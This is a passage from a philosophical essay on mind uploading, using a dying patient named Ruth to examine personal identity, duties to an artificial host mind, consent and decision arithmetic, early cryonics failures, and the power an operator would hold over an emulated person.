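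A superintelligent AI might not be able to settle the question either. Weir notes that some writers, including Bostrom and Turchin, expect such an AI to work out which procedures preserve a person. If Parfit is right, an AI that knew all the connections between Ruth and the upload would have nothing left to discover, and only a choice about how to use the word "same" would remain. If identity is a further fact, there would be an answer, but the AI could not calculate it from facts about brains and memories.

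The upload's own opinion would not help settle whether it is the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine that knocks a person out for a moment while it builds a perfect duplicate of her in an identical box. Two people wake up, and each remembers climbing in and is sure that she is the original.

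## What is owed to the artificial mind that acts as host?

Watanabe's plan may put another life at stake besides Ruth's. If he is right that the artificial hemispheres would be conscious before surgeons connected them, someone may already exist in the machine she hopes to move into. Otherwise, her living hemispheres will have no conscious partner to merge with, and her experience may never spread beyond the tissue that is about to die.

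The Uehiro Oxford Institute avoids this dilemma by treating the artificial halves as empty. An empty device might work if it had everything it needed for consciousness but stayed off until Ruth's signals reached it. But engineers can't train Watanabe's network without running it, and according to Research Features, consciousness would "likely kick in" once the training succeeded. The engineers could copy the trained network to a second machine and keep the second machine off until the operation. It might still become conscious with memories of the training, and the engineers would have to decide what to do with the first machine.

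Sotala's *Coalescing Minds* describes an exocortex, an artificial extension that works with the brain as smoothly as the brain's own parts work with one another. A person's personality could gradually move onto it as her brain aged. Such a device might not need a host. If it started blank and learned everything while connected to Ruth, no other mind would be there before hers. But it would have to learn to see, speak and reason in the year she has left.

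Nobody could tell in advance whether a trained device was conscious. In *Creating Conscious Machines*, Watanabe (2024) defends testing this by joining the device to a living brain. The test might change or destroy the conscious host it was meant to detect, and the subject's report might still not show whether there had been one.

### Could a "neutral" mind have interests?

Research Features describes the host's neutral consciousness as "one-size-fits-all", which suggests that a company could train one host and copy it for every patient. What the company would owe each copy depends on whether the host has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it.

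Ota's *Ethical Issues of Novel Trans-boundary Cases in Neurotechnology* sets out two views of why consciousness matters morally. On one view, only experiences that feel good or bad count, so a device that merely saw colours would have no interests. On the other, any experience deserves some concern. Ota's team surveyed 472 English speakers about brain organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown from stem cells. People judged it less acceptable to make an organoid if it could feel pain, and also if it could see. A survey can't show which view is right, but this one suggests that calling a host mind's experiences neutral would not reassure everybody.

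Watanabe's host would need more than sight. It has to store Ruth's memories by mechanisms like the brain's, so it would finish training with memories of a lifetime of video unless the engineers disabled those mechanisms during training. If they did, the host would resemble Henry Molaison, an American who had a brain operation in 1953. Afterward he could form almost no lasting memories of events, but he still had preferences and doctors could still hurt him.

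A virtual body would give the host more to lose. To control a body, a network has to learn which movements are its own and what damages it, and engineers usually train such networks by rewarding some results and penalising others. That alone doesn't prove that the network feels anything. But Watanabe wants to copy all the wiring of a human brain, including the circuits for fear and pain. Engineers could leave those circuits out, but then the upload would lack them too, and a Ruth who could not be frightened or hurt would be a different woman. The more accurately the device can reproduce Ruth, the more reason there is to think that it had interests before her upload.

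Building an artificial mind to act as host would not excuse its makers from their duties to it. Bostrom, in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, holds that deliberate design does not reduce a being's moral status. He also argues that duties begin before the being exists, since there is a moral reason not to set up something now that will harm someone later. If engineers trained the host to welcome the operation, its agreement would show only that the training had worked.

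### What joining could do to the host

Work on joined minds has mostly concerned people. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) considers pairs of consenting adults whose brains exchange signals through an interface, and does not cover AI. At one extreme, a "harmonized pair" share some thoughts and feelings but remain two people. At the other, a "singular duo" have merged completely into one mind with a character drawn from both. Between these extremes, the degree of merger depends on factors such as how long the link lasts, how much control each partner keeps, and whether either can still think or remember without the other.

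If Ruth and the host merged completely, the speed of the merger would matter to both of them. Zohny and Savulescu distinguish the chain of psychological continuity from the direct links that make it up, such as a memory or an intention. A sudden merger could break many links without breaking the chain, and they describe this as a kind of death for the earlier identity. In a slow merger, both identities might persist. Ruth's merger would have to happen within months. She would bring sixty-one years of memories, so she might feel like herself with some films in her head that she had never watched. The host would bring only its training, and so little of its character might remain that merging would be almost as bad for it as dying.

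There might be two hosts. If the engineers trained the artificial hemispheres separately, each could have its own mind. If they trained them as a single brain, they would have to disconnect the halves before the operation, and both the host and Ruth would go through a split-brain procedure.

Joining might instead displace one of the minds. Zohny and Savulescu warn that one partner could be "locked out" of a merger while the other controlled everything the pair did and said. Suppose Ruth's left hemisphere controls her speech. In the hybrid that contains it, she would do the talking, and the host in the artificial right hemisphere might have no way to complain. In the other hybrid, her mostly speechless right hemisphere would be joined to an artificial left one that had learned language in training. The host might then speak for both of them, and Ruth could be locked out. Her family would hear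 a fluent voice in either case. Zohny and Savulescu suggest that the law could require an interface to show its users exactly how it is being used. A record of the signals crossing Ruth's chip would show which side had sent them, but not whether anyone was trying to object.

Ruth's memories could also overwrite the host's. An artificial network stores what it learns by adjusting its connections, so new training can erase what it learned before. For the host, this would be like rapid dementia, with a stranger's memories replacing its own. Ruth would gain a machine with no rival memories, but the host might have survived and merely come to believe it was her. The operator could save a copy of the host before the operation. In Choi's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg calls losing only the time since the last backup a "partial death". But a backup would help the host only if somebody ran it, and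 a company that had sold the hardware to Ruth would have little reason to do so.

The host would fare best if the two minds continued side by side. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose brains are linked at the thalamus, show how much two people may be able to share without becoming one. Zohny and Savulescu recount that each twin can report what the other's eyes see and move some limbs that the other's brain controls. The twins also say that they talk to each other silently, though nobody seems to have tested this. But if Ruth and the host stayed as separate as the twins are, the procedure would have failed Ruth, because she would die when her living hemispheres died, and the host would go on with a collection of her memories.

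Zohny and Savulescu think separation may be justified if either member of a merged pair wants a "divorce", because nobody should have to share their experiences with someone else. For Ruth, separation would mean dying of cancer. In 1971, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a similar case, in which a person wakes up attached to a famous violinist who will die without the use of that person's kidneys. Thomson argued that this person, whose position is like the host's in Ruth's case, may disconnect herself.

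### Whose thoughts would they be?

After the operation, it might be impossible to ask the two minds separately what they want. KAKEN's record of Ota's grant defines "subject melting" as a state in which a person can no longer clearly tell her own thoughts from thoughts that are not hers. If a hybrid said "I want to carry on", the wish could be Ruth's, the host's, or that of a new mind formed from both.

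Zohny and Savulescu believe that ordinary medical ethics can handle most such cases. They imagine a singular duo who turn back into two people for a few hours each week. The merged mind wants to take antidepressants, but one or both of the separate people do not. Zohny and Savulescu treat this as a conflict between three patients whose interests a doctor can weigh. This seems right as long as the doctor can tell the patients apart, which she can't do in cases of subject melting.

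An advance directive, a document recording people's wishes in case they later can't decide, might help. If the host can use language, the engineers could ask what it wants before connecting it. But Zohny and Savulescu point out that a merger may change people's values, so the merged mind might reject a directive for doctors to end it, and it is unclear whose wishes should then prevail.

People may also overlook the host because it is helpful. Ota's team surveyed 1,081 English speakers about implants that supported a patient's memory, desires or self-control, and respondents tended to see the device as part of the patient's mind. The team also surveyed 720 people about a network of connected brains. They were generally less inclined to see memories stored there as part of the user's mind, but they did so when the other people in the network were cooperative. Those who saw the network this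 way also viewed the technology more favourably. If the public reacted to Ruth's operation in the same way, people would see the host as part of Ruth, rather than as somebody else, unless it was difficult.

JST's *Experimental ELSI Research Toward the Future of Brain Modifications* describes a later project, led by Ota, to find the values people implicitly hold and build them into ethical codes for linking brains. Such codes would be easier to enforce because people would accept them. But if public sympathy depends on how cooperative a mind is, a code based on that sympathy could fail to protect the hosts least free to refuse.

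### Prototypes and donors

Many bad hosts would be built before a good one. Watanabe wants to build and test machines to discover which kinds of neural activity produce experience, and he told Research Features that the science needs such tests just as aircraft design needs prototypes. The last few networks to fail before one worked would behave almost like a mammal's brain, and they might have seizures or see a scrambled world. A prototype could inherit a disorder from its donor's brain or acquire one through the engineers' mistakes.

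Gizmodo quotes a warning that the first conscious machines would be like infants with severe mental disabilities, and that they would experience their own deficits with no one to represent them on an ethics committee. "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses," Sandberg says more bluntly in Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*.

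A laboratory might not be free to switch off its failed emulations. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's argument that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a human patient, it is wrong to do the same to that patient's emulation. Laboratories could then fill up with incurable software "patients" that use expensive computers and from which researchers learn nothing. Unlike a doctor, however, an operator can save the patient's state, stop the machine and wait for a cure, which ends any suffering for the price of storage. Ruth would be buying much the same thing from Nectome. But a laboratory could easily forget its promise to wait for a cure, since the patient is a file and has no relatives.

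Chomanski (2022) argues that protecting vulnerable emulations depends more on designing institutions than on individual ethics. That seems especially true of hosts, because the people who know most about them also need them to work. An independent guardian with the power to stop an experiment would protect a host better than its makers' good intentions would.

The makers would also owe something to the dead people whose brains supplied the wiring. Someone who leaves her brain to research expects scientists to study it, but she has not agreed to become the template for a conscious machine, or for thousands of copies sold to strangers. The makers would need her specific consent for that.

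Calling the host neutral also conflicts somewhat with believing in brain preservation. If a dead brain's structure holds memories and character, as Nectome's clients believe, some of a donor's might enter the host with her wiring. Training would change the strength of the connections and could erase most of this, but a host that woke up with the donor's fear of water, for example, would be neither neutral nor entirely new. Overwriting the host might then destroy what was left of the donor. Engineers could try to blend several donors' wiring, but no two human brains match neuron for neuron, so the blend might not work.

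### How careful should researchers be?

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposes a principle of analogy for animal emulations, whose moral status he considers uncertain. He explained to Gizmodo that researchers should assume an emulation may have the same mental processes as the original. In *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), he suggests that if an experiment would be too painful for a mouse, it may be too painful for an emulated mouse.

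The principle is easy to follow with small animals. Few countries restrict experiments on flies, and a programmer can block the activity that corresponds to pain more easily than a vet can anaesthetise a mouse. The principle also doesn't rely on a simulation's size, which is a poor guide to how closely it resembles an animal. Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild, a simulated infant, had only 21 neurons in each brain region, but its many connected regions arguably made it more like an animal than much larger simulations of generic cortex.

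The principle requires far more when the brain is human. Watanabe's host would have human wiring, so it should be compared with a human being. No ethics committee would let researchers keep a person in front of a screen for a lifetime and then overwrite her for someone else's benefit.

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on all work that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas made a milder proposal in 2025, under which organisations would try to build conscious systems only if this would contribute significantly to understanding consciousness and preventing suffering, and only with effective safeguards. They would also move in gradual stages towards systems that are more likely to be conscious. Watanabe's research might meet the condition about understanding, because he wants to learn what produces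 experience, and his work on the fly's visual system is a sensible early stage. A company that made hosts to sell to patients would find it harder to satisfy Butlin and Lappas's conditions.

Such caution could stop useful work for the sake of machines that feel nothing. Emulations might lead to treatments for brain disease and spare many living animals from experiments. But suppose a laboratory needs 200 prototypes, and there is a 10% chance that machines of this design are conscious. The prototypes would probably all be conscious or all not, so the laboratory would be taking a 10% chance of harming 200 minds. Checking the first few would not settle the matter, because the laboratory has no reliable test for consciousness.

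This is a good reason to let work on flies and mice continue, with safeguards against pain, and to hold back on human-scale hosts until someone finds a better test. Ruth and people like her would die because of the delay. But medicine already accepts deaths of this kind. Thousands of people die each year waiting for a transplant, and surgeons still don't take a heart from a patient who might be conscious.

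## Can a person rationally choose uploading and validly consent to it?

Ruth has to decide without knowing whether an upload would be conscious or would be her. The choice can still be rational, just as patients can rationally agree to risky operations. Whether it is depends on how likely each outcome is and how much she would gain or lose by it.

### The wager against uploading

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011) that nearly everyone should refuse to upload. He calls his argument Searle's Wager, after John Searle, who denied that computers can think, and models it on Pascal's argument for believing in God. Someone who refuses goes on living whether or not computers can be conscious, and can still have any treatments and implants that leave her brain in place. Someone who uploads will live longer and think faster if Kurzweil is right that computers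 can be conscious. If Searle is right, she will be dead and an unconscious machine will have replaced her. Agar argues that even a person who is 80% confident in Kurzweil's view should refuse, because a 20% risk of death outweighs what she would gain.

Agar thinks she would gain little because he expects medicine to defeat ageing and most diseases before anyone can upload a person. People offered uploading would then be healthy, perhaps with centuries ahead of them. An upload's extra intelligence would satisfy few of the desires they already have, and it might remove some. Agar suspects that most parents find the thought of no longer caring about their children as chilling as that of being unable to protect them.

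Sato and Ota (2024), in *Is it Rational to Choose Mind-uploading?*, review the debate that followed. Agar originally held that any chance of death above zero made uploading irrational. The philosopher Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* that nobody could live by such a rule, because too many actions might lead to death. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) recounts, Agar conceded the point and appealed to modesty instead. He argued that we should take seriously the possibility that other people are right and we are wrong when they have the same evidence and no ulterior motive. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he would not bet his life on it for a small cash prize.

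Philosophical Disquisitions objects that this bet only restates the wager. The small prize also makes refusing look more sensible than it would be for Ruth, who could gain years of life. If she dies before medicine defeats ageing and before anyone can upload a person, it doesn't matter to her which comes first. Agar himself makes an exception for people with terminal cancer, who may have little to lose.

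Refusing to upload is also a gamble. Hayworth imagines people a century from now asking why their grandparents rejected technology that could have preserved their brains, and concluding that their grandparents died of "ignorance and superstition". But he assumes that uploading will work, which Agar doubts.

### Putting numbers on the choice

The choice is easier to examine with a formula. Let $p$ be the chance that Ruth survives as an upload with a good life, and $V$ the value of that life. Let $q$ be the chance of a bad existence, such as captivity under an operator who ignores her wishes, and $D$ the harm it would do her. If $L$ is the value of the biological life she would give up, uploading is the better bet when

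$$pV - qD > L.$$

We can measure everything in good years, so that $D$ is the number of good years it would take to make up for the bad existence. Suppose that $p$ is 10% and $V$ is 1,000 years. The chance is this low because Ruth needs the preservation to work, someone to revive her, the upload to be conscious and the upload to be her. If each step has a little better than an even chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of all four is about 10%.

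The table compares a healthy person, who would give up 30 good years, with Ruth, who would give up one. Two of the cases also include a 5% chance of a captivity as bad as 2,000 good years are good.

| Person | Expected gain ($pV$) | Expected harm ($qD$) | Life given up ($L$) | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no risk of captivity | 100 | 0 | 30 | Upload |
| Healthy, 5% risk of captivity | 100 | 100 | 30 | Refuse |
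| Ruth, no risk of captivity | 100 | 0 | 1 | Upload |
| Ruth, 5% risk of captivity | 100 | 100 | 1 | Refuse |

If the only risk is death, Ruth can accept far worse odds than a healthy person. She should upload if her chance of success is above 0.1%, while the healthy person needs 3%. But the fact that she is dying only slightly raises the risk of captivity she can accept. With these figures, the healthy person should refuse if that risk is above 3.5%, and Ruth if it is above about 5%.

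Gäb, in *Should You Upload Your Mind?* (2023), overlooks this risk. He imagines a man who offers to scan a dying patient's brain for a small fee. Gäb thinks that the patient cannot know whether he would still exist after the upload, but should probably accept because he has nothing to lose. The patient has nothing to lose only if death is the worst that can happen. Suppose that technicians preserved Ruth's brain after a natural death, so she gave up no life. With these values for $V$ and $D$, she should still want the good outcome to be more than twice as likely as the bad one.

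The harm could also be far greater than 2,000 years. A forum discussion of Agar's paper, *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, suggests that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture it for aeons. If Ruth set $D$ at two billion years, she should refuse unless the risk were below about one in 20 million, which is too small for anyone to estimate.

Very long lives cause the same problem in the opposite direction. By this formula, a one-in-a-million chance of living a billion good years is worth 1,000 good years, ten times as much as a 10% chance of living 1,000. A company could therefore justify any price and any risk by promising a long enough life.

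Agar gives a reason to resist such promises. A one-in-ten chance of winning a million dollars and a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning a hundred million are both worth $100,000 on average, but most people would much rather have the first ticket. The larger prize isn't a hundred times as good for them, since a million dollars already buys many of the things they want. If each extra year of life is likewise worth less than the one before, the healthy person's answer changes. Suppose the value of $y$ more years is $\ln(1+y)$. Thirty certain years are then worth 3.4, a 10% chance of 1,000 years is worth 0.7, and even a 10% chance of a billion years is worth only 2.1.

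But extra years of life may not lose value the way extra dollars do. People spend their first million on what they want most, whereas a good year at 700 might be worth as much to the person living it as one at 70. Philosophers have not settled whether rational people should decide by multiplying probability by value when the chances are tiny and the stakes enormous. Ruth can avoid part of the problem by giving little weight to any argument that depends on probabilities too small for anyone to estimate.

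### Choosing a life one can't imagine

Ruth may be unable to put a figure on $V$. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it and also changes what they care about. In *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul (2014) imagines that you could become a vampire, painlessly and permanently. All your friends have done it and love it, but they can't explain to a human what it is like, and their preferences are now those of vampires. People normally make big decisions by imagining themselves in each possible future, and Paul argues that they can't do so when one of those futures involves a transformative experience. Her real-life examples include having a first child and, for someone born deaf, getting a cochlear implant.

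Life as an upload could be at least as strange. Ruth might think a hundred times faster than her sister, live in a simulated body and meet other copies of herself.

Some philosophers answer that people can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can say what they saw. Because everyone enjoys it, looking would be sensible. Chang also argues in *Transformative Choices* that the experiences Paul describes raise no difficulty for standard theories of rational choice.

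The mystery box helps Ruth less than it might seem to. People who have looked into the box are still ordinary people, so their enjoyment is good evidence. An upload's praise for its new life is weaker evidence, because the upload might have no experiences, or its operator might have adjusted it to be content.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests deciding by a weighted average of what a person values now and what she might value later. Suppose Ruth now thinks a year as an upload would be worth 0.4 of an ordinary year. She expects a 70% chance that, once uploaded, she would rate it at 1.2, and a 30% chance that she would rate it at 0.2, which gives an average of 0.9. If she weights her present rating and this expected future rating equally, each year as an upload is worth 0.65 of an ordinary year, so 1,000 of them are worth 650 ordinary years. Paul objects that this treats Ruth's future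 self as a third party whose wishes she has to balance against her own. The objection is stronger for uploading than for parenthood, because the upload might be a different person.

Paul thinks people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover who they will become. That is a reasonable question for someone who could also go on with her present life, but Ruth can't. She doesn't need to know exactly how good life as an upload would be if she is confident that it would be better than being dead. Sato and Ota likewise argue that people could choose uploading rationally even if it will certainly transform them. For Ruth, then, the risk of a terrible life as an upload is a bigger obstacle than not knowing how good a good one would be.

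### What she would have to understand

Valid consent requires more than a rational choice, because it also depends on how other people treat the person choosing. In medicine, consent is valid only if patients have the relevant information, are capable of deciding, and decide voluntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* adds that research participants may withdraw at any point. The standards are higher when a procedure is risky, drastic or controversial, and when the person offering it has a conflict of interest. All four of these factors would be present if a company sold destructive brain scans.

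Nobody could tell Ruth her real odds, but that need not invalidate her consent. People can give informed consent to early drug trials before researchers know all the side effects. Some philosophers say patients can also consent to transformative treatments, provided they know how poorly they understand them and still prefer to go ahead.

The company would have to admit to Ruth that it doesn't know whether an emulation would count as a genuine revival, a question that divided the practitioners surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues. It should also tell her that engineers might run and delete hundreds of imperfect emulations before one behaved like her, and that any of them might be conscious and remember signing the consent form. The Carboncopies Foundation lists discarding imperfect emulations among the field's ethical problems. Gizmodo mentions other hazards that belong on the form, including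 illegal copying, editing and instant erasure.

Patients in clinical trials tend to overestimate how much they will benefit, and a promise of immortality is unlikely to make their expectations more realistic. The startup Nectome had taken more than $200,000 in deposits by April 2018. That month, MIT's Media Lab ended a subcontract with the company after a magazine described how Nectome was promoting its technology, according to *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018).

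### Pressure on the dying

One common view is that consent stops being voluntary when the person making the offer has unfairly removed the other options, as a robber does when he demands money at gunpoint. Nectome did not give Ruth cancer, so on this view her lack of other options doesn't make her consent involuntary. Some people would still say that she can't choose freely because her only alternative is death. But the same is true of a patient who accepts an unpleasant drug because nothing else will save her life, and nobody thinks that doctors should withhold the drug.

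Laakasuo, Sundvall, Francis and colleagues (2023) note in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* that people who fear death more are more likely to approve of uploading. This could mean that fear impairs their judgement or, equally, that they have a stronger reason to want what uploading promises, and a survey about an imaginary technology can't show which.

Pressure from other people is a clearer danger. The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1992 that merely having the option of euthanasia can lead families to pressure patients to take it. With preservation, relatives could push Ruth either way. Her sister might beg her not to disappear for ever, while her heirs might resent losing $250,000. If she worries that refusing would lead to worse care, she is not choosing freely either. Her doctors could remove that worry by guaranteeing her the same pain relief and nursing whatever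 she decides.

### Scanning someone who is still alive

Sandberg points out in Choi's article that destroying a brain to emulate it would be like assisted suicide with an unknown probability of success. The people who scan Ruth will have saved her life if the upload is her and killed her if it isn't, and a court would have to judge them without knowing which they had done.

American law makes no provision for such a scan. Compassion & Choices (2026), which campaigns for assisted dying, lists 13 states and the District of Columbia as allowing it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *New York Enacts Medical Aid in Dying* (2026) explains that New York, the latest of these states, follows Oregon's model, under which a doctor prescribes a lethal drug to a mentally capable, terminally ill adult, who takes it herself. The model does not allow someone else to end her life with a scanner, and a victim's consent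 is generally no defence to homicide.

This is why Nectome has to wait for a nurse to declare death. McKenzie and colleagues write that preservation would work best if it started before then, as it sometimes does with pets, but that they know of no jurisdiction where this would be legal for people. The law therefore lowers the quality of the preservation Ruth could buy. But it also prevents a company from killing its customers based on an unproven theory of survival, which seems a good reason to accept the lower quality for now.

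Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig to People* (2026) reports ethicists' warnings that combining assisted dying with a commercial brain-preservation service could push the limits of what Oregon's law was intended to allow. Legislators meant to give people some control over a death that was already close. A company that earns money from scheduled deaths has an interest in when its clients die, so the doctors who assess Ruth should have no connection with Nectome.

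People with dementia are worse off than Ruth. They may lose more of the memories they hope to preserve each month they wait, but they can't use the law until they are within six months of death. By then most will have lost the capacity to consent.

### Does her signature bind the upload?

Ruth would give her consent decades before anyone acted on it. The nearest thing in medicine is an advance directive, which doctors follow when a patient can no longer decide for herself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. Ruth would be in that position while in storage. Her directive could specify the methods of revival she accepts, which Nectome already asks about, and the conditions under which her brain should stay in storage.

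Once an upload is awake and able to make decisions, the directive loses its authority and she should decide for herself, whether or not she is Ruth. If she is Ruth, she can change her mind like any other patient. If she is someone else, Ruth had no right to take over her affairs.

The same reasoning applies to copies. Suppose Ruth signs a contract under which a copy will work for ten years to pay for the hardware. The operator starts two copies, and both remember signing. The operator still has no right to either copy's labour, since people can't sign themselves into slavery, let alone sign someone else into it. One copy also couldn't consent to an experiment on the other. Ruth can permit an operator to make copies from her brain, but each copy must consent for itself to what happens afterwards.

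A damaged upload is a harder case. Suppose Ruth has left instructions to delete any upload that can't recognise her family, and the one that wakes up can't. It is confused, but it enjoys music and doesn't want to be deleted. Philosophers disagree about similar cases involving patients with dementia. Ronald Dworkin gave priority to the values people held when they could still run their own lives. Agnieszka Jaworska replies that patients who still care about things have interests of their own, even if they need help to act on them. In *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, Walsh treats dementia as a transformative experience and argues that the preferences people develop after it begins deserve weight.

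Jaworska and Walsh seem more persuasive about uploads, because Dworkin assumed that the earlier and later patient were one person, and nobody can be sure of that here. Pausing the damaged upload until someone could repair it would also respect part of what Ruth wanted without destroying a mind that wants to live.

### Which safeguards would help?

Staged consent would divide the decision into smaller ones. Ruth could agree to preservation now and leave the choices about scanning, running and copying until people know more. American rules already let blood donors give broad permission for research that nobody has planned yet. But a blood sample can't suffer, so broad permission is much riskier for a brain. Once Ruth is in storage, though, nobody can consult her until an upload is already running. The first waking should therefore be short and serve mainly to ask the upload whether she wants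 to continue.

A guaranteed right to stop would change the calculation most. If Ruth could end a bad existence within two years, and so limit $D$ to 2 instead of 2,000, a 5% chance of captivity would subtract only a tenth of a good year from her expected total. Uploading would again be the better choice, both for her and for the healthy person. However, an operator who would hold her captive is also the one most likely to disable the off switch, so the right would protect her little unless someone outside the company could enforce it.

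The right would also need careful wording. Each copy should be able to stop herself but not the others. An upload might permanently delete herself in a moment of despair. Pausing her instead would avoid that mistake, but a paused upload can't ask anyone to restart her. One compromise is to pause her, wake her after a fixed interval, and delete her only if she still wants to stop. An operator could still edit her until she no longer wanted to stop, so the right would also have to protect her from changes she had not approved.

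Independent advocates could speak for Ruth when she can't. In *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Rothblatt argues that an ethics committee could consent on behalf of a mindclone that doesn't exist yet, much as parents do for a child. The comparison is fair only if the committee puts the new mind's interests ahead of the project's success, which Rothblatt requires it to do. Its members should have no stake in the company or in Ruth's estate. They would also need to be replaceable, since storage might outlast everyone who knew her.

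If an advocate used an AI model built from Ruth's diaries to predict what she would have wanted, the prediction would be weak evidence compared with instructions she had written for the purpose. Such models did poorly in new studies whose questions were unlike anything in their data, and whether to wake up in an unknown century is that kind of question. Neither the prediction nor the instructions could replace the upload's own answer once she was awake.

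## Who would keep an uploaded person running, and who would control them?

Even if the technology works and the upload is conscious and the same person as Ruth, she would depend on an operator for every moment of her existence. The operator could end it, and could also do many things to her that nobody can do to a person with a body.

### How long could an upload last?

If an uploaded person has the same chance $p$ of being lost each year, she will last $1/p$ years on average. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, she would last 1,000 years on average, but her chance of lasting that long is only 37%.

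Backups can do better with less reliable machines. Suppose the operator keeps two copies of Ruth at separate sites, each with a 1% risk of failure a year, and replaces any failed copy at the end of the year. She is lost only if both copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, so she can expect 10,000 years. But this assumes that nothing can destroy both copies together, and a bankruptcy, a war or a faulty software update might. If the yearly risk from such events is 0.1%, her expected life falls to

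$$\frac{1}{0.01^2 + 0.001} \approx 909 \text{ years}.$$

More copies would hardly help, because while the shared risk stays at 0.1%, no number of them can raise the average above 1,000 years.

| Arrangement | Expected life |
|---|---|
| One copy with a 0.1% yearly risk | 1,000 years |
| Two copies with a 1% risk each, checked every year | 10,000 years |
| The same, checked every ten years | 1,100 years |
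| Two copies checked every year, plus a shared risk of 0.1% | 900 years |
| Three copies checked every year, plus a shared risk of 0.1% | just under 1,000 years |
| Two copies checked every year, plus a shared risk of 0.02% | 3,300 years |

*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues) uses a simple model of failures to identify what matters most for keeping data indefinitely. It recommends finding hidden faults quickly, automating repairs, and making the copies more independent of one another. For Ruth, independence would mean separate companies in separate countries, running different software.

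The risks might not stay constant, either. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that wars, revolutions and seizures of property could start to happen on digital timescales. If most of society ran 100 times faster than it does now, an upheaval that used to come every 50 years would come every six months.

These figures concern the survival of Ruth's data. Someone would also have to pay to run her. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would fill at least 3,500 of the AI chips available in 2025. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, running Ruth would cost $61 million a year. Even if computing became a thousand times cheaper, she would need $61,000 a year, which about $2 million invested at 3% after inflation would provide. An operator short of money could pause her and keep the file, which would cost far less, and could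 save a little more by checking the file less often.

### What happened to the first cryonics patients

Cryonics organisations have the longest record of keeping clients who cannot speak for themselves. According to Perry (1992), all but one of the first 17 documented freezings, up to 1973, ended in failure. Perry works for the cryonics provider Alcor and has written a history of failures at other organisations.

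Most early cryonics organisations relied on relatives to keep paying for liquid nitrogen. In 1970 Robert Nelson, who ran the Cryonics Society of California, lowered a capsule containing four people into a vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, near Los Angeles. By his own account, he maintained it for a year and a half after the relatives stopped paying. Perry concludes that he then quietly let the four bodies thaw. *A History of Cryonics* recounts that a lawyer for one of the families led journalists to the vault in 1979. Nelson had stored nine people there, and none was still frozen.

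The families sued, and in 1981 the newsletter Cryonics reported awards of $928,594 against Nelson and the mortician who had helped him. The mortician's insurer paid $400,000. Nelson had no insurance and little money, and Perry writes that he paid only his legal fees. The case shows that a contract offers little protection once the organisation behind it has run out of money.

Some failures had causes other than a lack of money. In 1974 New York's health department told a facility to close at once or pay $1,000 a day, and its three patients went back to their families. In New Jersey, a policeman, Nicholas DeBlasio, tended his wife's capsule himself. Somebody damaged it while breaking ice off the lid, and after further leaks workers removed two decomposed bodies in 1980. The one success was James Bedford, who was frozen in 1967. His son moved him from place to place for about two decades before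 giving him to Alcor.

These organisations were tiny, and Perry says failures have since become rare. He credits people who have arranged to be frozen themselves and so have a personal reason to look after the others. Even so, the practitioners surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues put the risk of an organisation failing during storage at 33% on average. Spread over a century, that is about 0.4% a year. If that were the only risk, Ruth could expect 250 years. One practitioner feared that revival would stay too expensive for so long that everyone would forget the person in storage.

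An upload does have one advantage over a frozen body, because a second organisation can hold a complete copy of her.

### What an operator could do

An operator would have so much power over an uploaded person because an emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom define it, is only a state and a rule for updating that state. Both are stored in a computer's memory, and anyone who can read and write that memory controls the state, the rule, the inputs and the timing of each step.

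| Power | How the operator would use it | What Ruth would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop calculating the next state | Nothing, unless she can see an honest clock |
| Delete | Erase every copy of the state | Nothing |
| Rewind | Restore an earlier state | Nothing, because she would lose the memories made since |
| Copy | Write the same state to another machine | Nothing, because reading a file doesn't change it |
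| Edit | Change some numbers in the state or the rule | Perhaps an odd feeling, unless the edit removed that too |
| Change speed | Calculate more or fewer steps per second | The outside world slowing down or speeding up |
| Search memories | Question a copy | Nothing, in the original |
| Force to work | Make company, comfort or running time depend on working | Everything, but she could not leave |

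Changing the speed at which an upload runs could be cruel. If Ruth ran at 100 times normal speed, a weekend alone would feel like 200 days to her. At a hundredth of normal speed, her sister would age 27 years in what felt to Ruth like 100 days. Gizmodo asks whether an emulation should have a right to live in real time, so that it can deal properly with everyone else.

An operator can run a brain model without understanding it, so precise edits would be hard at first. The operator would not know, for example, which numbers stored the memory of a wedding. Crude edits require less knowledge. If the model included neuromodulators, the operator could imitate a sedative by changing a few values throughout the model.

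He could also work by trial and error. If he wanted Ruth to sign a contract, he could make a thousand copies of her, alter each one at random, show them all the contract, keep one that signed and delete the rest. The remaining copy would not remember any pressure. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experiments on exact copies could reveal a mind's psychological weaknesses, which an attacker could exploit in every other copy.

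An interrogator could use the same method to search her memories. If a copy refused to answer, he could restore her to the moment before the question and try a different approach. Each attempt would seem to her like the first, and after 10,000 of them he would know which threat or kindness worked best.

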